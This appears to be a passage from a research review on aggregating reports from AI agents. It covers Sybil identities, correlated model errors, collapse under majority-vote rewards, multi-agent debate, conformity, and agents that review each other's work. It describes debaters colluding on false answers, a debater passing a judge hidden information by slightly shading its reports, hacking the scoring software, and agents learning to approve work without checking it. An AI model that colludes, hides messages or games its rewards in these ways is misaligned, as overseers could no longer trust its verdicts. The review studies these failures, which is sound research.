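### Stakes and verified owners

Xiong and colleagues recommend either requiring reviewers to put down a deposit, which they lose if someone successfully disputes their review, or weighting reviews by the payments behind them. Either change would make 100 fake reviewers cost about 100 times as much as one. But a deposit deters lying only if someone can show that a review is false, and the designer may be using peer comparison because nobody can. Weighting by money also lets rich participants buy influence. Prost makes this criticism of Steemit, a blockchain-based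 social network that weights votes by each user's stake.

Stakes alone don't fix peer prediction either. Suppose the designer multiplies Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments by each identity's stake, and one party holds a fifth of the total stake. If the party enters as one identity, it can never be paired with itself and earns 0.065 per unit of stake. If it splits its stake equally among ten of the 50 identities, those ten can be paired with each other, and it earns 0.124 per unit. The wager avoids this because scores depend on the outcome of the event, so a party gains nothing when its identities agree with each other.

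The designer could solve this problem by learning who owns each identity, then treating the ten as one, never pairing them with each other, and paying for the work only once. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by verified identity or source of funds and limiting each group's total influence. Grouping by source of funds requires no new authority, but attackers who know about it can fund their wallets from separate sources.

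Verification relies on the trusted authority that Douceur considered necessary. Within one company or a managed marketplace, the operator can be that authority. Reid and colleagues distinguish these settings from open environments, where agents operate over public infrastructure and no central body governs them all. In open environments, a designer might require proof that a real person is behind each agent. Prost describes one proposal, "pseudonym parties", where people obtain a credential by attending an event in person. People could still sell or rent their credentials, and a strict limit on agents per person would hinder companies that run many agents for legitimate reasons.

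Without verification, a designer can distrust all newcomers, but this penalises honest ones too. Prost cites work by Friedman and Resnick on a compromise in which pseudonyms are free but nobody can replace theirs with a new one. An agent could then stay anonymous but could not discard a bad record.

Ramji and colleagues object that a credential shows who is behind an agent, not whether its work is good. It also doesn't show that the agent's judgement is independent, since unrelated owners may deploy the same model.

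## Shared errors and training on consensus

Two honest agents with different owners can still provide little more information than one if they make the same mistakes. In the running example, two reports of "bad" raise the probability that the answer is bad from 0.10 to 0.64 if the agents err independently. If they always make the same errors, the second report adds nothing, and the probability rises only to 0.31.

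| Correlation between the agents' errors | Probability that the answer is bad if both report "bad" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.31 |

*LLMs as a Jury* measured the two middle correlations on mathematics and science questions. The average error correlation was 0.47 between models from different families and 0.68 between repeated samples from one model.

Peer prediction rewards this kind of dependence. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a correlation of 0.47 raises the payment for honest reporting from 0.065 to 0.215, even though the agents are no more accurate.

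### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time.

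Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On Helm, raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added about 5.5 percentage points to the agreement rate, while sharing a company added 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, sharing a company mattered more. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

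Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option will attract almost any model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to separate this effect from errors that pairs of models share for other reasons. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 models' mistakes to estimate how often the pair would agree on a wrong answer by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement averaged about 0.14 across ten benchmarks. So pairs share errors beyond what tempting options explain, though much less than the raw figures suggest. The raw figures still matter to a designer who counts votes, because a tempting wrong option misleads the vote whatever makes it tempting.

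Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that make different mistakes. They measured the similarity of two models' writing by compressing their texts together, after adjusting for character frequency. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. It barely varied with differences in meaning alone (0.141 against 0.139), so a panel whose members express different opinions may still make the same mistakes.

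Shared errors limit how accurate voting can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But without ground truth, a designer wouldn't know which model was best.

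Unanimous agreement among models is a more reliable sign of correctness in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury*, when four models from different families all agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They were right 77% of the time on the science questions in GPQA and 70% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects with up to ten options per question. Wrong answers in mathematics tend to differ between models, whereas in science the models seem to share conventions and shortcuts. However, of the six GPQA questions on which the panel's unanimous answer was marked wrong, two were grading faults, and on another the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

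Adding agents helps less when their errors are correlated. If four agents in the running example err independently, all four are wrong on 0.16% of answers. With an error correlation of 0.47, a formula in *LLMs as a Jury* gives 6.4%, or 40 times as many.

Asking each model repeatedly doesn't expose these errors either. In a small test of 46 GPQA questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, each model usually gave it with high confidence.

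Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it can't answer.

### Reports that add no information

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives an exact definition of a report that adds nothing. Let Θ be the truth, R the reports already in hand and Z a new report. Bara calls Z an "epistemic Sybil" if:

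I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left-hand side is the information that Z provides about the truth to someone who already knows R. Unlike the fake identities in the previous section, an epistemic Sybil doesn't require deception. An honest summary of earlier reports can qualify, because the definition doesn't depend on who wrote the report or how original it looks.

No rule can reliably tell copied reports from independent ones by their content alone. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and two agents that are each right 70% of the time both say yes. If the second agent copied the first, the probability that the answer is yes is 0.70. If they judged independently, it is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. A rule that uses only the reports gives the same probability in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.072 in one of them.

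It would also be a mistake to count all reports from one source as a single report. Suppose several agents read the same document, which is itself slightly inaccurate, and each makes its own reading errors. Extra readers help to average out the reading errors, but they can't correct the document. If the errors of any two reports have correlation r, the right discount for each of m reports is:

discount = 1/(1 + r(m − 1))

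With 32 reports and a correlation of 0.33, the discount is 0.089, so the reports are worth 32 × 0.089, or about 2.8 independent ones. Adding more agents can never raise this above 1/r, where r is the correlation, which is about three here. Bara shows that the formula is exact if the errors are normally distributed, all reports are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. Otherwise it is an approximation.

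Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. Each agent read a short memo about a fictional company and combined three figures to estimate its revenue. The memos were inaccurate by a random amount. Bara then combined the agents' estimates into an interval that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time.

The interval contained the truth in 94.0% of cases with one report, but in only 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo treated as independent. The interval was far too narrow because the average of 32 reports was only slightly more accurate than a single one. When Bara corrected for the shared memo, using a correlation of 0.33, coverage stayed between 85% and 94%.

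The remaining shortfall arose mainly because the agents, which were all the same model, tended to misread a memo in the same way. Their reading errors had a correlation of 0.72. Accounting for this raises the overall correlation between reports to 0.81, so 32 reports are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Coverage then stayed between 94.0% and 95.3%, though Bara decided to test this correction only after seeing the simpler one fall short.

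The number of memos mattered much more than the number of agents. When 16 agents all read one memo and Bara treated their reports as independent, coverage was 40.0%. When each agent read a different memo about the company, coverage was 92.7%. Using one model for every report therefore did little harm when the agents had different evidence. This may not hold for ordinary questions, which models answer partly from what they learned in training. That knowledge acts like a document they have all read, and Bara invented the companies to exclude it.

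### What provenance records can and cannot fix

Trying to detect shared sources by looking for similar reports can fail badly. Bara tested a method that groups reports by the similarity of their written explanations. Varying the wording of the explanations more, without changing the estimates, raised the average number of groups by 1.4. Increasing the number of memos the reports drew on from one to four raised it by only 0.04. At every similarity threshold, the method either merged reports from different memos or separated reports from the same memo at least 85% of the time. Bara designed the wording to be misleading, so the test doesn't show how often the method would fail in practice.

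Provenance records, which list the sources behind each report, are more useful. They can show that 32 reports came from one memo, or that a report only summarizes others already collected. They don't show how strongly the reports' errors are correlated, so a designer must estimate that separately, for example from questions with known answers.

Records also can't prove that two sources are independent, because both may rely on a third that nobody recorded. Even a complete list of documents omits what a model learned in training, so a model asked only to paraphrase a report might correct it from memory. And if a designer gives independent reports more weight, agents have a reason to hide their common sources. Bara suggests that agents could use cryptography to prove that their sources don't overlap without revealing them, but leaves open how to make agents declare their sources honestly.

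### Rewarding the majority answer

Some developers train a model with a consensus reward, which is based on the model's agreement with itself. The model answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and training draws three samples per question and rewards those that match the majority. A sample with the more common answer earns the reward unless both of the others disagree with it, so its average reward is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. A sample with the rarer answer averages 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. Training therefore makes the common answer more common, which increases its advantage. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that the model ends up always giving the initial majority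 answer, as long as the majority doesn't change during training.

Training on the majority answer can improve accuracy. Suppose a model gives one answer to each question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the 60% answer is right on seven questions in ten while the 40% answer is right on the rest. Once the model learns to always give the majority answer, its accuracy rises from 54% to 70%, but it gets the other three questions wrong every time. The method is least dependable on hard questions, where *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities are much more common.

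The early gains can be large. In experiments by He and colleagues, a 1.7B model trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems initially improved as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and sometimes faster. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *From the Inside Out* that majority-vote training on the test questions raised a 7B model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 33% to 52%. Training on the correct answers to those questions raised it to 79%.

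Other models gained little or nothing. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found lasting improvement only in models that had already had extra training in mathematics. A 3B Llama model that otherwise failed did improve when the researchers first trained it on worked examples of reasoning, and improved more when they also trained it on extra mathematical text beforehand.

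### How the training collapses

With longer training, the reward usually keeps rising while accuracy falls. He et al. varied the settings and found that nearly all runs eventually deteriorated. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

In the extreme case, the model gives one answer to every question. Rahman and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model on science questions. It improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it moved towards a single output, which maximises agreement. A 1.7B model in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) settled on the answer 1. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1.

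Sharpening each question's majority answer doesn't explain why different questions end up with the same answer. He et al. found a clue when they varied the number of training problems. Over 600 steps, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but reward and accuracy diverged with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simple model of training. Each question has its own parameter, and all the questions also share one that pushes every answer in the same direction, such as a preference for a particular number. With N questions, each question's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training, while the shared parameter accumulates a push from all of them. A small initial preference for one answer can then grow until it overrides the differences between questions. Collapse occurs when the number of questions exceeds roughly:

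2.6/(λ² × G)

Here λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, and G falls as the model's initial confidence rises. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model initially favours each on half the questions, and λ is 0.1 (an illustrative value). If the model initially gives its preferred answers 62% of the time, the threshold is about 500 questions. At 70% it is about 1,900, and above 79% a small shared preference dies out however many questions there are.

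Real networks are less predictable. In a small network, Ding prevented collapse by removing the shared direction and caused it again by putting the direction back. But the network collapsed more often than the theory predicted.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's deduction for matches across different questions would remove the reward for always giving the same answer. Ding tried a related remedy, a bonus for varying answers across questions. The bonus stopped the network from settling on a single answer, but the network then fell into another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still suffered. Agents that hash each question defeat Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule in much the same way, by varying their answers without regard to the truth.

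*Don't Peek at the Answer* instead uses the reward to adjust the model's reasoning but not the words of the final answer, so training can't directly reinforce the answer "1". Accuracy then stayed close to that of a model trained on the correct answers.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that training also became stable when the researchers excluded questions whose majority answer was wrong. This suggests that wrong labels drive the collapse, but a designer needs ground truth to know which questions to exclude. But wrong labels don't always cause collapse. He and colleagues trained a model on just 32 problems, almost all with wrong majorities, and it still improved on other mathematics tests. They suggest that with so few problems, the model learns isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. Early gains from a consensus reward therefore aren't good evidence that its labels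 are right.

### Comparing answers within a group

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against others to the same question:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward)/standard deviation of the group's rewards

An answer's advantage is its score relative to the model's other answers to the same question. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. This comparison doesn't by itself reward agreement. If a model produces eight answers, two of them right and six with the same wrong answer, and the reward is for correctness, the two right answers get a positive advantage and the other six a negative one.

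| What earns the reward | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the ground truth | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Matching the majority | −1.73 | +0.58 |

When software checks each answer against ground truth, the six wrong answers gain nothing from agreeing. A right answer gets a larger advantage when it is rare. Yang and colleagues, in their survey of reasoning models, likewise distinguish the source of the reward from the method that uses it to update the model.

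Ding shows that removing the comparison with the group average wouldn't prevent collapse either. With three samples per question and a majority-vote reward, a simpler training method without that comparison moves the model in exactly the same direction on average as GRPO, though GRPO's average update is about 1.4 times as large.

GRPO will still reinforce wrong answers if the checking software accepts them. These answers earn the reward by passing the check, whether or not other answers agree with them.

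### Agreement across different models

A consensus reward can instead use the majority answer of other models. *LLMs as a Jury* compared training on each kind of consensus with training on true labels. The experiment sampled eight solutions to each of 6,000 primary-school mathematics problems and kept up to two per problem. Three models from other families supplied the cross-model consensus. The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH-500, in percentage points.

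| Source of the label | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority answer | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Consensus of three other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| Correct answer | +5.5 | +10.5 |

Training the smaller model on the other models' consensus answers produced most of the gain that true labels did, while training it on its own majority answers produced much less. The advantage disappeared with the larger model, perhaps because its own majority answers were already reliable enough. The researchers ran each version only once, so differences of about a point may be noise. The smaller model became less accurate on the type of problem it had trained on, by 1.3 points with the consensus labels and 2.3 points with its own.

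Another advantage of labels from other models is that they stay the same while the model trains, so it can't raise its reward by shifting the consensus towards a single answer. This experiment did not test that advantage. It used a single round of training on selected solutions, so it can't show whether the benefit would last through the hundreds of steps after which self-agreement fails. If all the models trained on each other's answers, the consensus could start to drift again.

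Fixed labels don't remove shared errors, either. When the other models all make the same mistake, training rewards the new model for repeating it. As the new model comes to match the others more closely, its agreement becomes less useful as a check on their answers.

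## Multi-agent debate and convergence on a consensus

Agents can also lose their independence without any training, by reading each other's answers before they settle on their own. Researchers use "debate" for two quite different procedures in which agents read each other's answers. In one, the agents work together towards a shared answer, and in the other, two agents compete to convince a judge.

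### Two procedures called debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, tested the cooperative procedure:

1. Several copies of a language model answer a question separately.
2. Each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning, then writes an updated answer.
3. The copies repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, by which time they almost always agree.

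Three debating copies of an early ChatGPT model scored 85% on school mathematics problems, compared with 81% for a majority vote and 77% for a single copy. On arithmetic, debate scored 82% and a majority vote 69%. Sometimes every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote can't do. But the margins of error on the school mathematics problems were about 4 points, as large as debate's gain over the vote. Debate also uses more computation than a vote, because each copy answers more than once.

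Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the competitive procedure for questions that are too hard for a human to judge alone:

1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, whose gain equals the loser's loss.

In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

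The judge hears only one line of argument out of many, but each debater has a reason to attack its opponent's weakest point. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't check this, so Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is too, and Bob points to it. After about 30 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The procedure depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

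### Information cascades

Two papers from 1992 describe how agents who learn from each other can all end up wrong: Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. The agents in a cascade want only to be right, unlike the managers who herd to protect their reputations.

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and agents speak in turn, each with its own signal that is right 70% of the time. The first agent reports its signal. The second does too, even if its signal differs, since the evidence is then evenly balanced and it may as well trust itself. If both say "yes", a third agent that saw "no" has two signals against one and puts the probability of "yes" at 70%. The third agent therefore says "yes" whatever it saw, so later agents learn nothing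 from its report and say "yes" too. If the first two disagree, their signals cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair.

A pair is right together 49% of the time and wrong together 9% of the time. The group therefore settles on the truth with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, however many agents speak. Nine agents voting separately would be right 90% of the time, and seven would be right 87% of the time. An observer who hears nine agents in a row say "yes" and treats them as independent will be 99.95% sure of the answer, but should be only 84.5% sure.

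In the running example, the cascade starts with the first agent, because an agent paid only for being correct says "good" whatever it saw. The next agent learns nothing from that report, so it is in the same position and also says "good". Every later agent does the same, and the group never learns of any "bad" signals.

Cascades give early speakers great influence. Suppose one party controls two of the nine agents in the 70% example and has both give the wrong answer. If all nine vote without seeing each other's answers, this cuts the group's accuracy from 90% to 65%. If the agents answer in turn, the two controlled agents speak first and nobody suspects them, every honest agent follows and the group is always wrong.

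### Whether discussion improves on a vote

In Du and colleagues' procedure, all the agents answer before they see the others' answers, so a designer could skip the discussion and count those first answers as votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested whether discussion improves on such a vote. They used five copies of one model and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
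|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from an arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and discussion 73.4%. With Llama, the vote leads by 2.5 points on those six.

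Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which an agent's beliefs behave like an urn of balls. Suppose there are five agents, and each one's urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each agent is right 60% of the time. In each round, every agent adds one ball to its urn for each of the five answers given, including its own. On average three of the five answers are right, which brings the urn to nine balls for the right answer and six for the wrong one, still 60%. The share rises to 73% if all five answers are right and falls to 40% if all five are wrong, but the average across possible outcomes stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

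Discussion makes the agents' errors more alike because all five urns receive the same balls. In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% after one round of discussion.

The theorem assumes that an agent starts out as accurate as the average of those it hears, and that it counts answers without weighing arguments. If each right answer added 1.2 balls because its reasoning was more convincing, one round would raise average accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. The theorem can't establish whether correct arguments are in fact more persuasive, which is an empirical question.

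Other theoretical work changes these assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats the initial vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that average belief in the right answer rises if confidence tracks correctness and agents give more weight to confident peers. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), this belief rises because training improves each agent's private criticism of the discussion.

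Choi and colleagues tried to create such a bias. When they locked in any correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%, but this method requires knowing the correct answers. When they had agents keep or adopt the majority answer, the average was 74% to 76%, no better than a vote.

Discussion can help a weak agent a lot if its peers are stronger. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that seeing other agents' answers raised Llama 3.1-8B from 43% to 79% on MMLU questions and from 3% to 54% on competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, gained only one or two points on the same tests. These results are a good reason to show strong models' work to weak ones, but they don't show that a group can outperform its best member.

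In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of extra thinking time. Three copies of a model either discussed each question for three rounds or reconsidered it alone for just as long. The accuracy and unanimity figures are in percentage points.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after discussion, compared with the initial vote | +1.2 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.2 |
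| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reconsidering alone | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Changes of answer already settled before the agent wrote any reasoning, in discussion | 65% | 52% | 49% |
| The same, when reconsidering alone | 22% | 35% | 13% |

For the last two rows, the researchers interrupted agents that went on to change their answers and made them answer immediately. Agents in a discussion had often settled on the new answer as soon as they read their peers' messages, so the reasoning they then wrote mostly justified a choice they had already made. In tests on Qwen, however, the peers' reasoning influenced agents about twice as much as the peers' answers alone.

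Discussion mostly strengthened the existing majority. When the copies began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they ended on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Batra and colleagues also ran some discussions for twelve rounds and looked at questions on which the copies had initially disagreed. Using the same kind of discount that Bara applies to reports from a shared source, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while three agents that had reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

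But agents don't always converge. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models discuss 50 political and social questions that have no correct answer. The models expressed strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, but in only 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet their final choices matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. The tone of the discussion was a poor measure of consensus here because it mostly reflected the instructions.

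### Correct answers abandoned under pressure

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured how often 23 open-weight models gave up a correct answer after reading scripted messages from peers. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. The table shows how often a model switched from its correct answer to the peers' wrong one.

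| Messages from peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| Wrong majority with one correct dissenter | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| Four wrong peers | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Four wrong peers, all sounding certain | 19% | 48% | 58% |
| Four wrong peers, each with a brief reason | 25% | 55% | 74% |

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. But if a model had kept a correct answer against one wrong peer, it probably knew the answer. Models still abandoned 15% of these answers on MMLU and 34% on GPQA when they faced four wrong peers.

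Switching can be reasonable from the agent's point of view. If five agents are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, an agent that disagrees with the other four should think there is a 98.5% chance that they are right. Switching becomes dangerous when the four are clones, have copied each other or have the same owner, and the agent can't tell.

Models vary widely in how often they give in to their peers. Faced with four wrong peers, models abandoned between 2% and 84% of their correct MMLU answers. More accurate models gave in less often, but larger ones did not. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to a majority ranged from 8% to 90% across four models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a rate of about 32% for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments. The tasks differ, but *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared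 models and people directly on a card-selection problem and found that models followed their peers more closely than people did.

A party that controls a minority of agents can exploit this tendency. In Choi and colleagues' urn example, if one of the five agents always gives the wrong answer, the honest agents' average accuracy falls from 60% to 56% after one round and 53% after two. Such an agent would gain more influence if it could also describe itself to the others. Batra and colleagues found that when a peer's stated track record was changed from poor to strong, the odds that an agent would prefer the peer's answer to its own rose by factors of 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7 in their three models. Calling the peer a professor instead of a member of the public had a smaller effect.

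Some models are much better than others at reaching a consensus when they are rewarded for agreeing. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and rewarded them only if all chose the same colour, although half preferred red and half blue. Agents running ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 71% of their games, often without exchanging messages, because they readily followed the majority of their neighbours. Six open models agreed in only 7.6% of theirs. If the choices had been "correct" and "incorrect" instead of two colours, the more capable model would have agreed on a verdict more often, but that verdict would have been meaningless.

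Seeing a discussion can also affect how a judge grades the answers that follow it. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had models answer 1,500 questions again after reading six scripted answers from peers. When all six were wrong, the models' support for the wrong claim on one benchmark rose from 14% to 33%. Six judge models then rated the revised answers with and without the peers' answers in view. On that benchmark, seeing the peers' answers led one judge to give higher ratings when the peers were all correct and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Four judges did the opposite, and one judge's ratings hardly changed.

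The experiment doesn't show whether the judges were siding with the peers, because the analysis didn't account for whether each answer agreed with the peers' answers. The judges were also unreliable to begin with. Without an answer key, they gave known correct answers an average of 3.9 out of 5 and known wrong ones 2.3. A designer can avoid the peers' influence by having judges rate the answer before seeing the discussion.

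### Collusion between two debaters

In the competitive procedure, the two debaters' rewards add up to the same total whatever they say. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, a pact that raises Alice's chance of winning by ten percentage points lowers Bob's by ten, so the pair has no extra reward to share. Agents that average their forecasts in a wager gain at the expense of other entrants, but this debate has no other entrants. Irving and colleagues add that repeated debates don't change the best strategy.

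But a constant total leaves the pair's combined reward unchanged when they collude, so even a small benefit from outside the game can make collusion worthwhile. Suppose each debater values a wrong verdict at v, and a debater telling the truth always beats one that is lying. If both defend the same false answer, each wins half the time and expects 0.5 + v. A debater that breaks the pact and tells the truth gets 1. In a single debate, the pact holds only if v is more than 0.5. But if each debate has a 99% chance of being followed by another, and one betrayal ends the cooperation for good, a v of just over 0.005 is enough. If one party controls both debaters, there is no risk of betrayal, and any v above zero is enough.

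Some rule changes would let both debaters gain together even without an outside interest. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that the debaters could then tell consistent lies. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that non-zero-sum rewards give debaters a reason to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. A debater might also hack the software so that both sides always win.

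Even a debater without a partner can pursue an outside aim while arguing honestly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them for other reasons. In their model, a debater reports a series of probabilities, and its opponent can successfully challenge only errors above a certain size. The debater can shade each report slightly to tell the judge something about an unrelated question, and the amount of information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small errors that persist over several rounds, which reduces how much the debater can convey this way but makes more work for the judge.

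Competition also fails if neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore requires that honesty be the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing power, not just for perfect ones. It describes a protocol in which one agent breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. The rewards are meant to ensure that debaters lose by making arguments whose flaws can't be found.

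Experiments have given competitive debate some support. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on questions about a text, but that longer debates between people did when the judge could ask questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a benefit from training models to debate copies of themselves. Qian cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, but gave mixed results on other tasks.

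### Remedies

Both procedures work better when agents must commit to an answer before the discussion. Irving and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59% of the time when it saw six random pixels. Debate raised this to 89% when the program arguing for the false digit had to name that digit in advance, but only to 74% when it didn't. In a cooperative discussion, sealed first answers prevent cascades and give the designer a vote that the discussion can't affect. They don't prevent agents from agreeing on a lie beforehand or from making the same honest mistake.

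Hiding identities stops a controlled agent from inventing a good track record, but it also conceals real differences in reliability. Hiding stated confidence seems less important, since the peers in Hussain and Nielbo's tests were less persuasive when they sounded certain. Confidence could be useful if it tracked correctness, as *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proposes. But an agent rewarded for persuading others would have a reason to exaggerate its confidence, so the designer would have to score that confidence against ground truth on at least some questions.

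Varying the agents has had mixed results. Choi and colleagues gave copies of one model different roles, such as doctor, lawyer or programmer. Two rounds of discussion were then more accurate than a vote on medical questions (84% against 82%) but less accurate on school mathematics (80% against 94%). Models from different families are more likely to make different mistakes, but a discussion can spread one model's mistake to the others, so it is safer to count their votes before they discuss.

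Rewarding dissent for its own sake is unlikely to help. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, a single correct dissenter cut the rate at which models gave in by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and 16 points on SimpleQA, but a "devil's advocate" who offered a second wrong answer made almost no difference. The designer would therefore want to reward dissent only when it turns out to be right, which requires a spot check or a judge who can follow the argument. Similarly, Irving and colleagues suggest that agents that say a question can't be answered should be rewarded only if they can defend that position against an opponent, since otherwise they could give that answer every time.

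Telling agents to stand firm also makes them reject good advice. In the same tests, the most effective published prompt raised by 8 points the share of correct MMLU answers that models kept, but lowered by 15 points the share of wrong answers that they corrected when their peers were right. The other prompts involved a similar trade-off. The exception was having the model work through the question before answering. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer, this raised the first share by 7 points and the second by 10. It made no significant difference in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo expect that search and other tools would help in those subjects by giving the agent evidence that doesn't come from its peers, but they haven't tested this.

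## Agents that repeatedly review each other's work

Two AI agents that repeatedly review each other's work can learn to approve it without checking the evidence, even when a rule requires them to check. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) showed this with a game that two later studies build on. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what stops the behaviour once it has started, and Luo and colleagues used their PROVE method to train a model not to do it.

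### The joint-task game

Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. Each episode goes as follows:

1. Each agent does its own task, such as checking whether a piece of code has a bug. Software logs every step it takes.
2. The agents exchange short messages about their work.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. The agents learn whether their verdicts were right. An agent earns 10 points if its own verdict was right and another 10 if its peer's was.
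5. Each agent writes a private note about what it has learned.

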